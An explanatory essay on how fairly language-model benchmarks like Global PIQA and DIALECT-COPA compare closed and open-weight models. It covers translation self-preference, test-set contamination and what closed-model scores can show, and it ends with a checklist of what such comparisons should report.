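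The choice of models matters just as much on other tests. On the Estonian WinoGrande, the change in score from English to Estonian differed by 13 points between two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

### Does Gemini have an advantage on items it translated?

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the translations of the first 50 parallel questions in *Global PIQA*, and Gemini 3 Flash drafted the rest. The organisers then tested Gemini 3 Flash and two newer Gemini models. A model might handle its own phrasing better than another model's, as Latxa may have done with the Western Basque stories that a Latxa model rewrote. The best open-weight model, Gemma, also comes from Google, so it might share some of this advantage.

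*Global PIQA* reports no measurement of such an advantage. The closest evidence comes from a different task, translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write test texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Each model then translated all the texts into English, and a separate program rated the translations, which ranked the models from first to third on each text.

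Each model ranked higher on its own texts than on texts the other two wrote. The advantage was 0.12 places for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude. When the model that wrote the texts also rated the translations, the advantages grew to 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55, and every model ranked itself first.

Xu and colleagues trace the effect to habits of phrasing that are strongest in languages the models write badly. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same strings of words many times, and Gemini translated these texts better than the other models did. In Kurdish, which has more training text, Gemini showed no advantage on its own texts even when it did the rating.

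The advantage on *Global PIQA* is probably smaller. People wrote the English questions, Gemini only translated them, native speakers corrected the translations, and no model judged the answers. The speakers changed the most in the languages Gemini writes worst, so they may have removed much of its phrasing where it would have helped. But a speaker who corrects only mistakes leaves the rest of Gemini's wording in place.

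The published data include the uncorrected translations and the amount of editing for every question, so anyone could test whether Gemini gains from its own wording. If it does, its lead over GPT-5.4 and Claude should be larger on lightly edited questions than on heavily edited ones in the same language. A stronger test would be to have another company's model draft a second translation of the same questions.

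The parallel questions also put the closed models at a disadvantage, because the organisers took a few of them from native items that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got wrong. Choosing questions that a model fails lowers its score, and newer models from the same company may share some of its weaknesses. The organisers did not use any open-weight model to select questions this way. The effect is probably small, since only a few of the 103 questions were chosen like this.

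### Have the models seen the items?

Contamination can affect both closed and open-weight models. XCOPA's test items and labels have been public since 2020, and the English originals for longer, so any recent model may have trained on them. DIALECT-COPA's 500 test items are available only on request, but this gives limited protection because two teams sent all of them to OpenAI when they tested GPT-4 in 2024.

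To test a closed model, researchers have to send the test items to its owner. They don't have to send the labels, but the company can easily match the items to the English COPA and its published answers. Whether the company trains on the items depends on its terms and how careful it is with the data, and nobody outside can check. Researchers can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending the items to anyone. They lose that advantage if they use a hosting service, as many do for models too large for their own machines.

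*Global PIQA*'s licence forbids training on its items or on synthetic text made from them. However, the organisers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate all the native items into English for checking, so Google's service processed them before publication. They used a paid account, which may have stricter data rules. The native items had also been public for some months when the organisers tested the newest models for the 2026 revision.

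Most developers who publish a model's weights keep its training data private, so open weights alone don't settle whether the model was trained on the test items. Only a few models, such as OLMo and Pythia, come with their training data, which researchers can search for those items. Even without the data, researchers can compare the probability an open-weight model gives to an item's original wording with the probability it gives to a new paraphrase. An unusually large difference suggests that the model was trained on the original.

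A model that has memorised the answer to an English item might be able to use it when the item is translated. DIALECT-COPA offers partial evidence on this. GPT-4 got 98.8% of the English items right and 59.5% of the same items in Cerkno. If it had memorised the English answers, they helped it little in Cerkno, because it couldn't read the dialect well enough to recognise the items. Memorised answers should help most in varieties that a model already reads well, such as Slovenian.

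Contamination in English would therefore tend to exaggerate the drop in score from a standard language to a dialect, since it raises the standard-language score more. It could also make a closed model look better or worse than an open-weight one, depending on which model's training data included more of the test. A direct check would use new COPA-style items that have never been online, translated into Slovenian and Cerkno by the original translators. If a model's score drops much less from Slovenian to Cerkno on the new items than on the old ones, memorization probably explains part of the original drop.

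### What can a closed model's score prove?

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give three arguments that closed models are unsuitable for most research that compares or explains models.

The owner of a closed model can change it at any time. One study found that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. Owners also withdraw old versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions from that study are gone, so nobody can repeat the experiment. The DIALECT-COPA experiment used a version of GPT-4 identified by its date, so readers know which model the researchers tested, but others can repeat the experiment only while OpenAI keeps that version running.

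A closed service may also combine its language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or other models. If such a service answers a Cerkno item correctly, researchers who see only the answer can't tell whether the language model understood the dialect or whether another component translated the item or found the English original online.

Finally, most closed services return only text, so researchers can't see the probability the model assigns to each alternative. They can ask it to choose between two sentences, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that this is a different task. If a camper without a pillow fills an old sweater with something, a model that understands the situation should assign "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if it would never produce either word on its own. Choosing between numbered options also requires the model to follow instructions, which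 larger and more heavily trained models do better. The usual COPA prompt, which asks for "1" or "2", may therefore exaggerate closed models' lead in common sense.

On this view, a closed model's score can serve as an *existence proof*, which shows that some system can do a task. GPT-4's 73.8% in the Cerkno dialect shows that in early 2024 a system could answer about three quarters of the items when given ten examples. It doesn't show that closed models in general handle dialects better, or that GPT-4 did well because it had seen more Slovenian. Ljubešić and colleagues conclude more generally that open models are less capable than closed ones. They cite similar results on other tests, but their own experiment has one model of each kind.

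Two of the organisers of *Global PIQA* helped write the paper on openness, and *Global PIQA* partly follows this advice. Its charts of score against model size show the closed models only as dashed lines, and it states that it doesn't compare the two groups directly. But another chart puts both groups' scores side by side for each region. *Global PIQA* also reports a remaining gap between the groups and recommends the test as a way to "clearly quantify" that gap, which is hard to do without comparing them.

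Many readers of these tests just want to know which available system works best in their language. A teacher in Idrija who wants help with texts in the local dialect doesn't need to know whether the language model or some other component produces the answers. Hidden instructions and thinking are part of the product she would use, so a test should include them. Telling her only that closed models can't support reliable inferences doesn't help her choose a system.

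Michaelov and colleagues recommend studying the systems people actually use when the research is about how those systems affect users or what harm they might do. They also allow that researchers could compare closed models as complete products if owners kept each version fixed and available. But they say researchers generally shouldn't choose a closed model just for its reported performance, and that reviewers may reject papers that ignore these problems.

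Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. A comparison of two products, such as "This service scored higher than that model on these items in March", is useful to the teacher but will soon be out of date. None of the studies here supports well the claim that models understand dialects better because they are closed, since closed and open models also differ in size, thinking and training data. The objections matter less when a gap is very large. In standard Slovenian, GPT-4 scored about 28 points higher than Mixtral, whereas two teams' results for GPT-4 on DIALECT-COPA differed by only four or five points.

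Open-weight results also need care, because compressing a model's weights, using different software or changing the prompt can alter its answers. The 2024 experiments, for example, used a compressed Mixtral. But with an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, researchers can record these choices, and others can repeat the run with the same weights years later.

### What a fair comparison must report

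- The exact version of each model, the date of the test and, for open-weight models, the size and any compression.
- The prompt, the number of solved examples, the thinking setting and the token limit for every model.
- The scoring method and the share of answers that the program couldn't read.
- Each model's score in English or the standard language next to its score in the translation or dialect, with the chance level.
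- Every model's answer to every item, so that others can run paired tests.
- The person or model that translated the items, and whether a model from the same company took the test.
- The date on which the items and labels became public, and the services that have already received them.
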